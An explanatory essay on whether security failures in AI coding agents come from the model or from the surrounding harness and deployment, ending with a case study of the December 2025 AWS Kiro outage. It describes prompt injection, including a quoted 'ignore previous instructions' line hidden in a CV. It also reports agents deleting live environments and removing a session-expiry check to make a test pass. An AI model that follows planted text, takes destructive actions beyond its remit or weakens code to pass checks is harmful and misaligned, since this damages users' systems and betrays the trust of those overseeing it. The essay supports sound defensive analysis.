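# Whether security failures in AI coding assistants come from the model or from the system around it

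## What an AI coding assistant is made of, and how its security fails

An AI coding assistant is a program that writes and changes software at a programmer's request. Early products such as GitHub Copilot suggested the next few lines while the programmer typed. Most current assistants are coding agents, which edit files and run commands themselves, read the results, and continue until the task is complete. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known, and both companies have published detailed accounts of how their agents work.

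AI coding agents can run commands, so they can also do damage. Since 2025 they have deleted live databases, obeyed instructions planted by strangers, written code that attackers could exploit, and shipped with faults in their own approval checks. One explanation is that the AI model is at fault, and another is that the cause is ordinary security engineering mistakes, such as too much access, missing checks and poor default settings. Choosing between them requires knowing what each part does.

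The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text, including requests to use tools. The harness, which some papers call a scaffold, is the conventional software around the model. It assembles the model's input, runs its tool requests and decides what needs permission. In its product glossary, Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The deployment is one organisation's setup around both, including the credentials it hands over, the permissions, the backups and the rules for reviewing changes.

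### The path of one request

When a programmer starts a coding agent in a project folder and types "fix this failing test", the model receives much more than that request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), from OpenAI, lists what Codex sends with it: standing instructions specific to the model, a list of available tools, a description of what the agent may do and when it must ask permission, any instruction files from the user or the project, and the name of the current folder. Each message has a role that indicates its priority: system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest. Claude Code sends similar information and adds notes it saved in earlier sessions.

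The model outputs text, which is either a final reply or a request to use a tool. Here it will probably be a request to run the project's tests, and nothing has happened on the computer yet.

Next the harness checks permission. Claude Code first looks at any rules written by the user or employer. It checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the session's permission mode. In manual mode the harness shows the command and waits for the user's decision, unless the command is harmless, such as listing a folder. In auto mode a separate classifier model reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as unsafe. According to Anthropic's security documentation, auto mode is now the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

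If the answer is yes, the tool runs, in this case on the programmer's own machine and under the programmer's own account. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that Claude can do anything the user can do from the command line. The test suite prints an error message, and the harness adds it to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The model then requests a search for the relevant source file, the file's contents, an edit, and another run of the tests, in that order. Each request goes through the harness. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool request, such as a note that the test now passes. A single request from the programmer can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

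This description holds for more than two products. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied forty coding harnesses in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* and describe the same cycle in general terms: the harness assembles the input, the model plans an action, the harness authorises and executes it, and the result becomes part of the input for the next turn.

The model's whole view of the computer is therefore a stretch of text that the harness has put together, and that text has a maximum length. When a long session nears the limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. A programmer who began the afternoon with "leave the billing tables alone" may by evening be working with a model whose input no longer contains the sentence. If the agent then alters the billing tables, it will look like disobedience, though the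 instruction went missing in the harness. (The company's advice is to put lasting rules in a project file, which the harness reads afresh.)

### Who controls each part

The developer trains the model and so shapes its capability (what it can do), its propensity (what it tends to do when nobody is attacking it) and its susceptibility (how easily an outsider's text can make it act against its user). Customers can steer a model with instructions but can't retrain it, so if it behaves badly enough, their remedy is to switch to another.

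The maker of the tool writes the harness, which includes the standing instructions, the choice of tools, the code of the permission check and the default settings. Codex and Claude Code have different defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex running locally starts with no network access and can write only inside the current project, and the operating system enforces both limits. Claude Code offers comparable limits on the commands it runs, but the user has to turn them on.

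An infrastructure provider supplies the computers that run the model, execute the agent's commands, or hold the customer's code and data. Its decisions affect security even when it has nothing to do with AI. For instance, a company that hosts databases decides how narrowly a customer can limit an access key and what happens after a delete command. When the agent runs in the cloud, the provider also decides which secrets the agent can reach. OpenAI removes the customer's secrets from its cloud containers before the agent starts work, and Anthropic keeps GitHub credentials outside the virtual machine that runs a cloud session.

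The customer is responsible for the rest. OpenAI (2026) describes how it sets up Codex for its own staff. Administrators confine the agent to a restricted area, list the network addresses it may contact, and block or require approval for particular commands. Employees cannot override the requirements that administrators enforce. A customer who runs Claude Code's cloud sessions on its own servers must also handle isolation, outgoing network traffic and code-repository credentials.

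In that example OpenAI trained the model, wrote the harness and was also the customer. In other arrangements, different organizations hold these roles. Customers can get Claude Code through cloud services from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Codex works with any model service that follows the same technical interface, so one company's harness may use another company's model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, calls agent security a shared responsibility and divides it among similar roles. That division is a fair description, but it doesn't settle who should have stopped a given failure. A company with several roles can also clear one of its products by blaming another, or by blaming its own staff.

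### Least privilege, approval prompts and sandboxes

Least privilege is the rule that a program or person gets only the access the task needs. The *least privilege* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, already covers processes that act on behalf of users, which fairly describes a coding agent. To fix a failing test, an agent needs the project folder and a way to run tests, but not the password to the live customer database.

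*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical organisation that doesn't follow the rule. The organisation lets an agent install software updates and gives it broad write access across the file system. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider has no right to delete logs. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for this pattern, in which someone with little authority gets a program with more authority to act for them.

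Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program because nobody knows in advance exactly which files and commands a bug fix will require. Granting access for each step and withdrawing it afterwards might help, but the Frontier Model Forum still lists this as an open research question. In practice, an agent on a programmer's laptop often starts with all of the programmer's access.

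An approval prompt is a request for the user's permission before a risky action. If the agent tries to delete a folder of old test results, the harness displays the command, and the user can allow it once, allow it from then on, or refuse. This protects the user only if they pay attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The figure doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, since most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, as the company concedes. It also comes from an announcement of the feature that replaces the prompts. Still, a person who has approved forty prompts could easily approve the next one without reading it.

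Letting a classifier decide whether to allow a command, instead of asking the user, removes the problem of fatigue, but the classifier is itself a trained model and can misjudge the command. The permission check, which used to consist of fixed rules and a human answer, then fails in some of the ways that models fail, so the line between model and harness is less clear than the definitions suggest.

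A sandbox is a closed environment for running code. It limits what the agent can do at all, while the approval prompt determines when the agent must ask. If a command run during the repair tries to send a file to an unfamiliar server, the connection fails inside a sandbox without network access, however persuasive the model's reasons for the request. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network. An agent misled by an attacker could send out the programmer's private keys if the network were open, or, if the file system were open, tamper with the machine to escape the sandbox and reach the network.

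A sandbox covers only the actions its makers chose to include. Codex's sandbox applies to commands that run through its own command-line tool. Many users also connect outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI programs to other services. Bolin notes that Codex does not sandbox these tools, so they have to enforce their own limits. The sandbox also won't stop an agent from misusing a remote database if the agent has a valid password and the rules permit the connection.

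### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. A coding agent might encounter such text in the documentation of a downloaded component, which it opens to find out why a test fails. A sentence there tells AI assistants to copy the project's passwords into a public bug report.

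The post's title compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into, say, a web form, and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can handle commands and data separately, so it never has to treat the contents of a form as a command. Prompt injection persists because a language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, and that text includes both the user's request and the stranger's sentence. Developers train models to favour instructions from trusted sources, and the roles that Codex attaches to each message support this, but a model with a strong preference for trusted instructions can still follow others. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and calls models "inherently confusable" deputies.

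He advises limiting what a misled model can do. Some practitioners use the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal that no single agent should have this full combination. A coding agent with network access usually has all three, since it reads the company's source code, opens files that outsiders wrote and can send data out. In its brief, the Forum also points out that the same injection may do little in a tightly sandboxed agent but cause a data leak in an agent with broad access to files and stored passwords.

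### Four kinds of failure

Sometimes an agent destroys data even though nobody has attacked it. The test in the example might fail because old records clutter a database table. The model requests a command to empty the table, but the settings in the project folder point to the live database instead of the test copy. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so it can restore the file, but it cannot undo a change to a remote database. This calls into question both the model's propensity to act without checking which database it is connected to and the decision to leave a live password where the agent would find it.

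For a planted instruction to work, an outsider has to supply it and the model has to be susceptible enough to follow it. A model that never does anything destructive on its own can still follow planted instructions, so a good record in everyday work is little evidence that it will resist them.

Flaws in the harness's own code are ordinary software bugs. The Australian Signals Directorate describes one general pattern, in which a system checks permissions once at start-up and keeps relying on the result after circumstances have changed. The model may have worked correctly or played no part in the failure. The maker can usually fix such flaws with an update, and many receive a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

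The last kind is insecure code in the assistant's output. For example, the failing test might concern logins and fail because the server rejects an expired session. The agent could make the test pass by removing the expiry check. This edit would break no permission rule, and no sandbox would block it, since editing that file was the task. The harm would come later, perhaps months later, when someone logs in to the live program with a stolen session. Review is the safeguard against this, and OpenAI tells its customers to treat Codex's suggestions like any other proposed change, running targeted tests and reading every altered line.

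A single event can combine these failures. For example, a planted instruction may only lead the model to write one insecure line of code. A bug in a permission check may also cause no harm for a year, until an injected sentence leads the model to request the one command that the check parses incorrectly.

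## The two explanations and the tests that could tell them apart

Suppose a model follows an injected instruction and a faulty permission check lets the resulting command through. One person can blame the model and another can blame the check, and both describe the event correctly. Evidence can settle their disagreement only if they say what would have happened had one part been different.

According to the model explanation, a better model in the same setting would have avoided most of the harm. According to the system explanation, the same model would have done little harm inside a sound harness and a careful deployment. "System" here means everything around the model, including the infrastructure provider's part. Both explanations can be true of the same incident, because either change might have been enough to prevent it. Much of the argument comes from people who show that one explanation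 is true and conclude that the other is false.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) make the best-known case for looking beyond the model. They start from the premise that the harm in an output usually depends on how someone uses it. For example, a phishing email may contain only a warning that a deadline is close and a request to click a link. A marketing department could send the same words, and what makes the phishing email malicious is the page it links to.

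The next premise is that the model lacks this context. Whoever asks for the email doesn't have to show the model the page, and an adversary has good reason not to. The model therefore can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer who wants the model never to write a phishing email must make it refuse to write any email at all. Any milder rule will let some attacks through and block some honest work. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must be mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means mail scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which have existed for decades.

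They allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and they don't call training or testing models useless. They limit the argument mainly to misuse, where the user is the adversary. They think it applies less strongly to many other failures, including accidents and prompt injection, but they don't work those cases out.

The premise about harm holds up well for coding agents, since emptying a table is routine on a test copy and a disaster on the live one. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports that participants agreed on the general point that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one place and a catastrophe in another. The premise about missing context is weaker, because in an accident nobody is hiding anything. The user would tell the model which database is live, the harness could add that fact to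 the input, and the model could request a command that displays the database's address before it empties anything. If the model doesn't check, the missing context is partly its failure. Insecure code is closer to the exceptions, since a login that never expires is a flaw in almost any program that needs a login.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agreed with several of these points but objected to the blanket conclusion. He argues that the right place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the system or the deployment, and that finding it takes skill and care. His thesis is about where to intervene, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor begin with where a safety question can be answered, so a reader can accept much of both. For example, judging whether a deletion is harmful requires knowing which database it affects, but training the model to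 check first may still be a sensible fix. How often the model is the right place to intervene remains in dispute, and for coding agents the answer will vary with the kind of failure.

### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers who certify aircraft and medical devices have long had to judge a component and the whole system separately. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) applies that experience to AI. "Upstream" safety work is done on the general model. Developers measure what it can do, experts try to break it, and the developers refine it. "Downstream" safety work is the older discipline, dating from about 1950, and assesses a system in the place where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on its force because it touches frail people. In a factory, where maintenance staff are most at risk, the important control may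 be a way to disable the robot before they start work.

A downstream analysis begins with a hazard, meaning a situation that could lead to harm, and works back to the failures that could combine to produce it. For the emptied table, it might show that the customer loses the data for good only if the model requests the deletion, the harness lets the request through, the password permits it, and the backups are missing or out of reach. Engineers try to design systems so that no single failure produces the hazard. By that standard, an organisation has a design fault if one mistake by the model can permanently erase its data, however good the model is. This doesn't excuse an error-prone model, because McDermid and colleagues want critical components to be highly reliable as well as backed up.

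They also warn about common-mode failures, in which two safeguards fail in the same way at the same time. Their example is a proposal to use one AI system to confirm that another is safe, which could fail if both learned from the same data. Similarly, in Claude Code's auto mode, a sentence that misleads the model might also mislead the classifier, and an investigator would then be wrong to count two independent failures.

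The paper suggests how to connect the two kinds of work. Upstream testers would describe general ways a model departs from what people intend, and downstream analysts would trace each one through a particular application. For a coding agent, one description could be "follows instructions found in files", and the customer would then ask which passwords and network connections the agent can reach when that happens. McDermid and colleagues present this as a research proposal. They note that some attacks on models succeed tens of percent of the time, while downstream targets can limit failures to one in a million operations or fewer. Whether that gap is unacceptable, they add, depends on the use.

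### Capability, propensity and susceptibility

A model can cause a security failure in three ways, and each needs its own test. Suppose an agent empties a table in a live database. The model may have lacked the capability to tell from the settings file that the database was live, which an investigator could test by asking it which database the settings refer to. It may have been able to tell but not have checked, which is a matter of propensity. The investigator could test this by watching what the model does over many ordinary tasks without a reminder. Or the model may normally check, but have skipped the step because a stranger's comment in the code described the database as a test copy. This is susceptibility, and the investigator could test it by repeating the same tasks with misleading text planted in the files.

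Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference between capability and propensity into mathematical form. For a capability, the chance of success on a task rises steadily with the model's level θ:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the chance changes around that point, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. For a propensity, θ has to lie between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂:

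P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

The constant A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. In these formulas, more capability never lowers the chance of success, but a propensity can lower it by being too weak or too strong. For example, a coding agent with too little caution might empty the wrong database table, while an overly cautious agent might ask about every command until its user turns the questions off.

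In their experiments, capabilities and propensities together predicted a model's results better than either did alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities and reports that the earlier gain involved the tendency to answer without the necessary knowledge, on tests in which half the questions had no answer in the given passage. This tendency is similar to guessing which database is live. But the researchers produced high and low levels of each propensity by changing the instructions they gave the models. In a coding agent, the harness supplies the standing instructions, so a tendency that users notice in a product may come from the harness as much as from the model.

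The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for makers of the most advanced models, makes a similar distinction. It lists capabilities and propensities separately as sources of risk, and a third list covers factors such as access to tools, human oversight and poor infrastructure security. Susceptibility has no list of its own. The closest item, vulnerability to adversaries who remove a model's guardrails, is in the third list with features of the model's surroundings.

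Evidence from attacks suggests that a model's susceptibility needs to be measured separately from its capability. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models with planted text. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of difficult science questions, yet attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Across all the models, science score and attack success had a correlation of −0.31, which is weak and, with so few models, could easily be chance. Dziemian and colleagues think that how a developer trains a model matters more than the model's capability. Evidence that a new model writes better code therefore doesn't show that it is harder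 to mislead.

### Five tests

Five comparisons could help to separate the explanations. The table gives the result to expect if one part is the main cause.

| Test | If the model is the main cause | If the system is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model and hold the system fixed | The failure rate changes a lot | The rate stays about the same |
| Change the system and hold the model fixed | The rate stays about the same | The rate changes a lot |
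| Take the model away | The failure cannot happen | A person or a simple script can still cause it |
| Compare with human developers who have the same access | Agents fail more often on the same tasks | People fail about as often |
| Follow the rate as models improve | The rate falls even if the system doesn't change | The rate stays level until someone changes the system |

The competition was a controlled comparison of models, since they all faced the same scenarios, except that a few couldn't read images and skipped some. The seventeenfold difference between the best and worst models is good evidence that the model matters to prompt injection. The results don't give the success rate of attacks on any real product, because attackers could read the whole conversation before writing their text and didn't spend equal effort on every model. An unchanged rate would have been harder to interpret,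 because replacing one model with another can't reveal a weakness that all the available models share. In fact, one family of attacks, with only small changes in wording, worked on nine of the models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

Changing the system has the opposite problem. A large improvement is too easy to get, since any model becomes harmless if the harness takes away all its tools. The result is informative only if the agent can still do its work, and it bears on the charge of poor engineering only if a competent security engineer would have asked for the change anyway, such as a password that opens only the test database. The kind of change also matters, because new standing instructions, unlike a sandbox, work by changing what the model requests. If they reduce the failures, the result is evidence about the model too.

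An investigator can replace the model with a short script that sends the harness the same requests. If a permission check misreads a certain command, it will also do so when the script sends it, and the flaw is an ordinary software bug. Prompt injection won't work on a script that treats documentation as plain data, because the script can't follow instructions it contains. Deletions fall between these two cases. A script with the live password could empty the table, so the access was dangerous even without a model. But nobody would have written that script to repair a failing test, and the experiment doesn't explain why the agent sent the command.

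The comparison with people addresses that gap and resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to assess marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists without it. Programmers also delete live databases by mistake, so a list of accidents involving agents proves little without a rate for people. The rate also needs the right denominator. If agents run a hundred times as many commands as programmers and cause ten times as many deletions, they are ten times safer per command, but the company still loses data more often than before. Even with equal access, programmers and agents may have different information. For example, a programmer may remember a colleague's warning that was never included in the agent's input. A difference in failure rates would then be partly due to what the harness and the customer supplied.

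A rate that falls over the years is weak evidence by itself, because makers update the harness along with the model, and customers may give a better model more access. A cleaner test runs old and new models in one fixed harness. Dziemian and colleagues did something close to this when they replayed 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded in the competition. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. However, people had developed some of the attacks against the older model but none against the newer one, so the true improvement is probably smaller. Some progress in models is also consistent with the system explanation, because a model that errs half as often still does damage if the system lets every error through.

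The reliability of all five tests depends on how closely the test setting resembles the real one. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that most tests of capability and propensity examine isolated prompts, and that their scores often fail to predict what happens in deployment. Incidents may be impossible to repeat. An outside investigator usually has a single event, described by someone involved in it, and has to argue from the model and the safeguards that were in place.

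### An invented example with two models and two harnesses

Suppose a company runs the first two tests together, trying models A and B in harnesses X and Y. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that lead to the harmful action. All the numbers are invented.

| | Harness X | Harness Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 4% |
| Model B | 10% | 1% |

The company now uses model A in harness X. If it changes only the harness, the rate falls from 40% to 4%, a drop of 36 points. If it changes only the model, the rate falls to 10%, a drop of 30 points. Changing both lowers the rate by 39 points, far less than the 66-point sum of the separate drops.

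An attack succeeds only if the model follows the planted text and the harness lets the resulting action through. Suppose model A follows the text 80% of the time and model B 20%, and harness X lets through 50% of the harmful actions and harness Y 5%. The success rate is the product of the two rates, so it is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for A in X, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for B in X, 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for A in Y, and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 for B in Y. Starting from A in X, changing only the model reduces the rate by 0.3, and changing only the harness reduces it by 0.36. Together these reductions add up to more than the 0.39 from changing both, because an attack that B ignores and Y would have blocked anyway is counted in each of them but can only be prevented once.

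The harness's share of the problem depends on which of several correct calculations is used, and the data don't determine that choice. If the company changes the harness first, that change accounts for 36 of the 39 points, or 92%. If it changes the model first, that change accounts for 30 points and the harness for the remaining 9, or 23%. Averaging the two orders gives the harness 58%. Comparing the reductions as ratios, using logarithms, gives it 62%, because changing the harness cuts the rate by a factor of 10 and changing the model cuts it by a factor of 4.

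Epidemiologists know that the shares of disease attributed to separate causes may not sum to their combined share. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example with two hazards, where no worker is exposed to both. Calculated separately, the hazards account for about 17% and 38% of the cancers, but together they account for about 44%. In other cases, the separate shares can add up to more than 100%, as they do in the invented example, where a new harness would prevent 90% of the successful attacks and a new model would prevent 75%. Published comparisons of real models and harnesses have a similar problem. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) attributes 53% of the variation in coding ability to the model across all its runs, but 81% in a subset with better-matched pairs.

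In the company's table, harness Y cuts successful attacks tenfold with either model, and model B cuts them fourfold in either harness. These ratios hold only because the stages are independent. If harness Y used model A itself to review actions, a text that misled the model might also mislead the reviewer, and the 4% would be higher. The improvement in percentage points also depends on the starting setup. Switching to model B gains 30 points for a company with harness X and 3 points for a company that already has harness Y.

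### Cause, remedy and responsibility

What caused a failure, where the next one is easiest to prevent, and who should answer for it are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. Suppose an agent empties the live billing tables even though its user's instruction to leave them alone was still in its input. The model's disregard of the instruction and the live password in the project folder both caused the failure. Removing the password is probably the easiest remedy, because the customer can do it in minutes. The developer might need months to train a better model and still couldn't promise that it would never ignore an instruction.

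If the deletions then stop, the customer has found a good fix but hasn't shown that the model was sound. The same model may still ignore instructions where it needs no password, for instance in code it has permission to edit. Nor would a successful fix to the model show that the surrounding system was sound. If a developer trained the model to refuse every delete command, the tables would be safe from it, but an intruder could still find the password in the folder. A fix can work without addressing the cause, as when mail scanners block phishing emails. Dziemian and colleagues also separate cause from remedy. They found large differences between models but still recommend defences in the surrounding system, because every model they tested failed some of the time.

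Under the "least cost avoider" principle, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention, the party that could have prevented a harm most cheaply should be responsible for it. In the billing example, that would probably be the customer. But they also argue that developers should morally bear some of the cost of harmful uses because they profit from the good ones, and that argument doesn't depend on who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. In a later essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan treat that year's incidents as mainly a security matter and still want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

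Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people like to see safety as a property of the model because accountability would then be simple. The developer would pay if its guarantees failed and otherwise owe nothing. The system explanation can be just as convenient for a developer, who can then attribute any accident to the customer's misconfiguration. A contract may divide the loss differently, so a customer who agreed to keep its own backups may have to pay for a deletion that began with the model's mistake.

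## The AWS outage of December 2025 and the claim of user error

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage involving Kiro, a coding agent its engineers were using. Amazon was both the vendor and the customer. It launched Kiro in July 2025 and also sells it by subscription. The Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused the outage. In February 2026 Amazon replied that the cause was user error and blamed a misconfiguration.

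### The two accounts

The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro make certain changes to a live system in mid-December. The sources said that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. An environment is the set of servers and settings on which a service runs. Engineers sometimes delete and rebuild one because that can be quicker than repairing it, but customers lose a live service until the rebuild is complete.

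Amazon published its rebuttal the next day. It said the event affected a single service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had asked about the interruption. Amazon traced the interruption to a "misconfigured role". In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. Amazon said any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. A spokesperson told the news site The Stack that an engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

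The two accounts agree on a good deal. Amazon accepts that its engineers were using an AI tool, though it calls this a coincidence, and nobody disputes that the engineer's role allowed too much. The Financial Times reported that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Amazon's decision to make peer review mandatory for production access afterwards fits that report. ("Production" means the live systems that customers use.)

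Amazon and Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, differ somewhat on the size of the outage. Amazon calls it brief but gives no duration, and places it in one of its two regions in mainland China. Quinn writes that Cost Explorer went down across AWS's entire separate Chinese partition. Both could be right if one region ran the service for the other.

Kiro's actions matter more, but there is little public information about them. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted a live environment. The best evidence that the model was at fault therefore comes from anonymous sources, whom Amazon has contradicted on the cause but not on the deletion.

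Employees also told the Financial Times about a second outage, which involved Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon coding assistant. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and described the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire, a technology news site, that the second event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. The company had also told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error, not AI error", as quoted in Landymore's *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*. Amazon therefore accepts that there were two events but disputes where the second one happened. The second event's date is also uncertain, since a Reuters report in The Standard puts both outages in December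 and other outlets mention only "recent months". Without an account of what Q Developer did, the second event adds little evidence that the model was at fault.

### The approval prompt and the role

Amazon also pointed out that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action". This is separate from the engineer's permissions. The role determines whether AWS carries out a command it receives, and an overly broad role doesn't switch off the approval prompt in Kiro's harness.

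If the prompt was working as Amazon describes, someone saw a request to delete the environment and approved it. Otherwise, someone had already set Kiro to run such commands without asking. Amazon hasn't said which happened. The phrase "without intervention" suggests the second, though it could also describe an engineer who approved every step without reading it. An engineer who read and approved the deletion shares the agent's mistake, but if no engineer saw the request, the mistake was the earlier decision to turn off the approval prompt.

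Kiro's documentation also describes a looser default than Amazon's statement does. According to *Privacy and security*, the desktop version starts in Autopilot mode, which applies changes to files immediately and lets the user review them later. Commands need approval unless the user has listed them as trusted. In the command-line version, according to *Managing tool permissions*, the user can trust a single tool, such as the one that operates AWS services, or all tools at once. Amazon's phrase "any action" is therefore too broad, but under the documented defaults a command to delete a live environment should have triggered a prompt. These pages date from May to August 2026, and Amazon has been replacing parts of the permission system, so they are only a rough guide to Kiro's behaviour in December 2025.

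It is also unclear who made the "user error". If the role was broader than expected, whoever configured it may have made the mistake, and the engineer may not have known about it. The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. That sounds like a policy, which an individual engineer is unlikely to have set. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production at all, and that such access needs peer review "AI or not". Her criticism supports the system explanation, but it faults the organisation more than the user.

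### Could any tool have caused the same outage?

Amazon is right that an outage like this doesn't require an AI agent. In 2017 an AWS employee investigating a slow billing system meant to remove a few servers, but entered part of the command incorrectly and removed many more. According to the company's explanation, quoted by CIO, the employee was authorised and was following an established procedure. Ordinary automation can also fail. AWS blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour outage in October 2025 that disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and Alexa, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

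These cases support the claim that the permission was necessary for the harm. With a narrower role, AWS would have refused the deletion, whoever or whatever requested it. But the chance of an outage during a given task depends on two things:

P(outage) = P(the role permits the deletion) × P(someone or something requests it, given that the role permits it)

Amazon's argument is about the first factor. The second could be very different for a person and an agent. Suppose engineers with this role would wrongly delete a live environment in one task out of 10,000, and an agent would do so in one out of 1,000. A person could still have caused the same outage, but giving the work to the agent would make such outages ten times as common. Amazon's sentence would also be true if the two rates were swapped, so we can't tell from it whether the agent made the outage more likely.

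The comparison with "any developer tool" is also flawed because a script deletes an environment only if someone wrote it to do so. By the Financial Times's account, the engineers gave Kiro a problem and Kiro came up with the deletion. Amazon itself warns customers about this kind of behaviour in Kiro's *Security considerations*, a page from June 2026. The page states that the agent may interpret requests in unexpected ways, and gives the example of a request to "optimize" some servers that ends with Kiro shutting them down. It also advises against turning off confirmation prompts in production and tells users that they are responsible for everything Kiro does. The warning doesn't measure how often Kiro fails, but it describes a tendency that a script lacks and that would be worrying in an engineer.

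The 2017 mistake also differed in that the employee had a sensible plan but mistyped a command, whereas Kiro's mistake was reportedly the plan itself. People make bad plans too, but an engineer who intended to rebuild a live service would probably know that customers would lose access during the rebuild, and might ask a colleague first. Kiro's input may not have identified the environment as live, in which case the harness or the engineer deserves part of the blame for the plan.

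Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, objects to the name of Amazon's internal review process, "Correction of Error", in Surfing Complexity's *Why I don’t like “Correction of Error”* (2025). He thinks it implies that incidents result from errors and that reviewers need only find and fix them. Elezea's *Why "Correction of Error" Gets Incidents (and Product Failures) Wrong* (2026) expands on his observation that working systems are full of defects that never cause an outage. The overly broad role may have been one of these defects, and its history could help explain the outage. If engineers had used the role for a year without deleting anything, the role alone would not adequately explain why the outage came in December. If Kiro was the first to use it, there is no record of human behaviour to compare with Kiro's. Amazon's access logs could probably show who had used the role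 before.

### The safeguards added afterwards

AWS introduced staff training as well as mandatory peer review. The Decoder argues that these measures fit poorly with the claim of simple user error because they came only after the incidents. That conclusion seems hasty, since a sensible company would also add a reviewer after a purely human mistake. AWS's customer guidance, *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis*, lists identifying human error without providing training or automation to prevent it as bad practice, a standard that Amazon's response met better than its press statement did.

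The new rule is weak evidence about what caused the outage, because a second engineer can stop a bad plan whether it came from a colleague or from Kiro. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't defined "peer" or said whether the rule covered access by agents.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a later, more specific restriction inside the company. One team has a Kiro agent investigate alarms from live systems. Almost 97% of the agent's tool calls only read information, and the team can put controls on the rest. The agent recommends what to do, and the engineer on duty decides. An agent restricted this way could still suggest deleting an environment, but the suggestion alone would do no damage.

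### What data would check Amazon's statement

Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It told The Register, a technology news site, that it had seen no "compelling evidence" that incidents were more common with them. When The Register asked again in March 2026, Amazon stood by the statement but supplied no data that outsiders could analyse, according to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, an extract from The Register's article.

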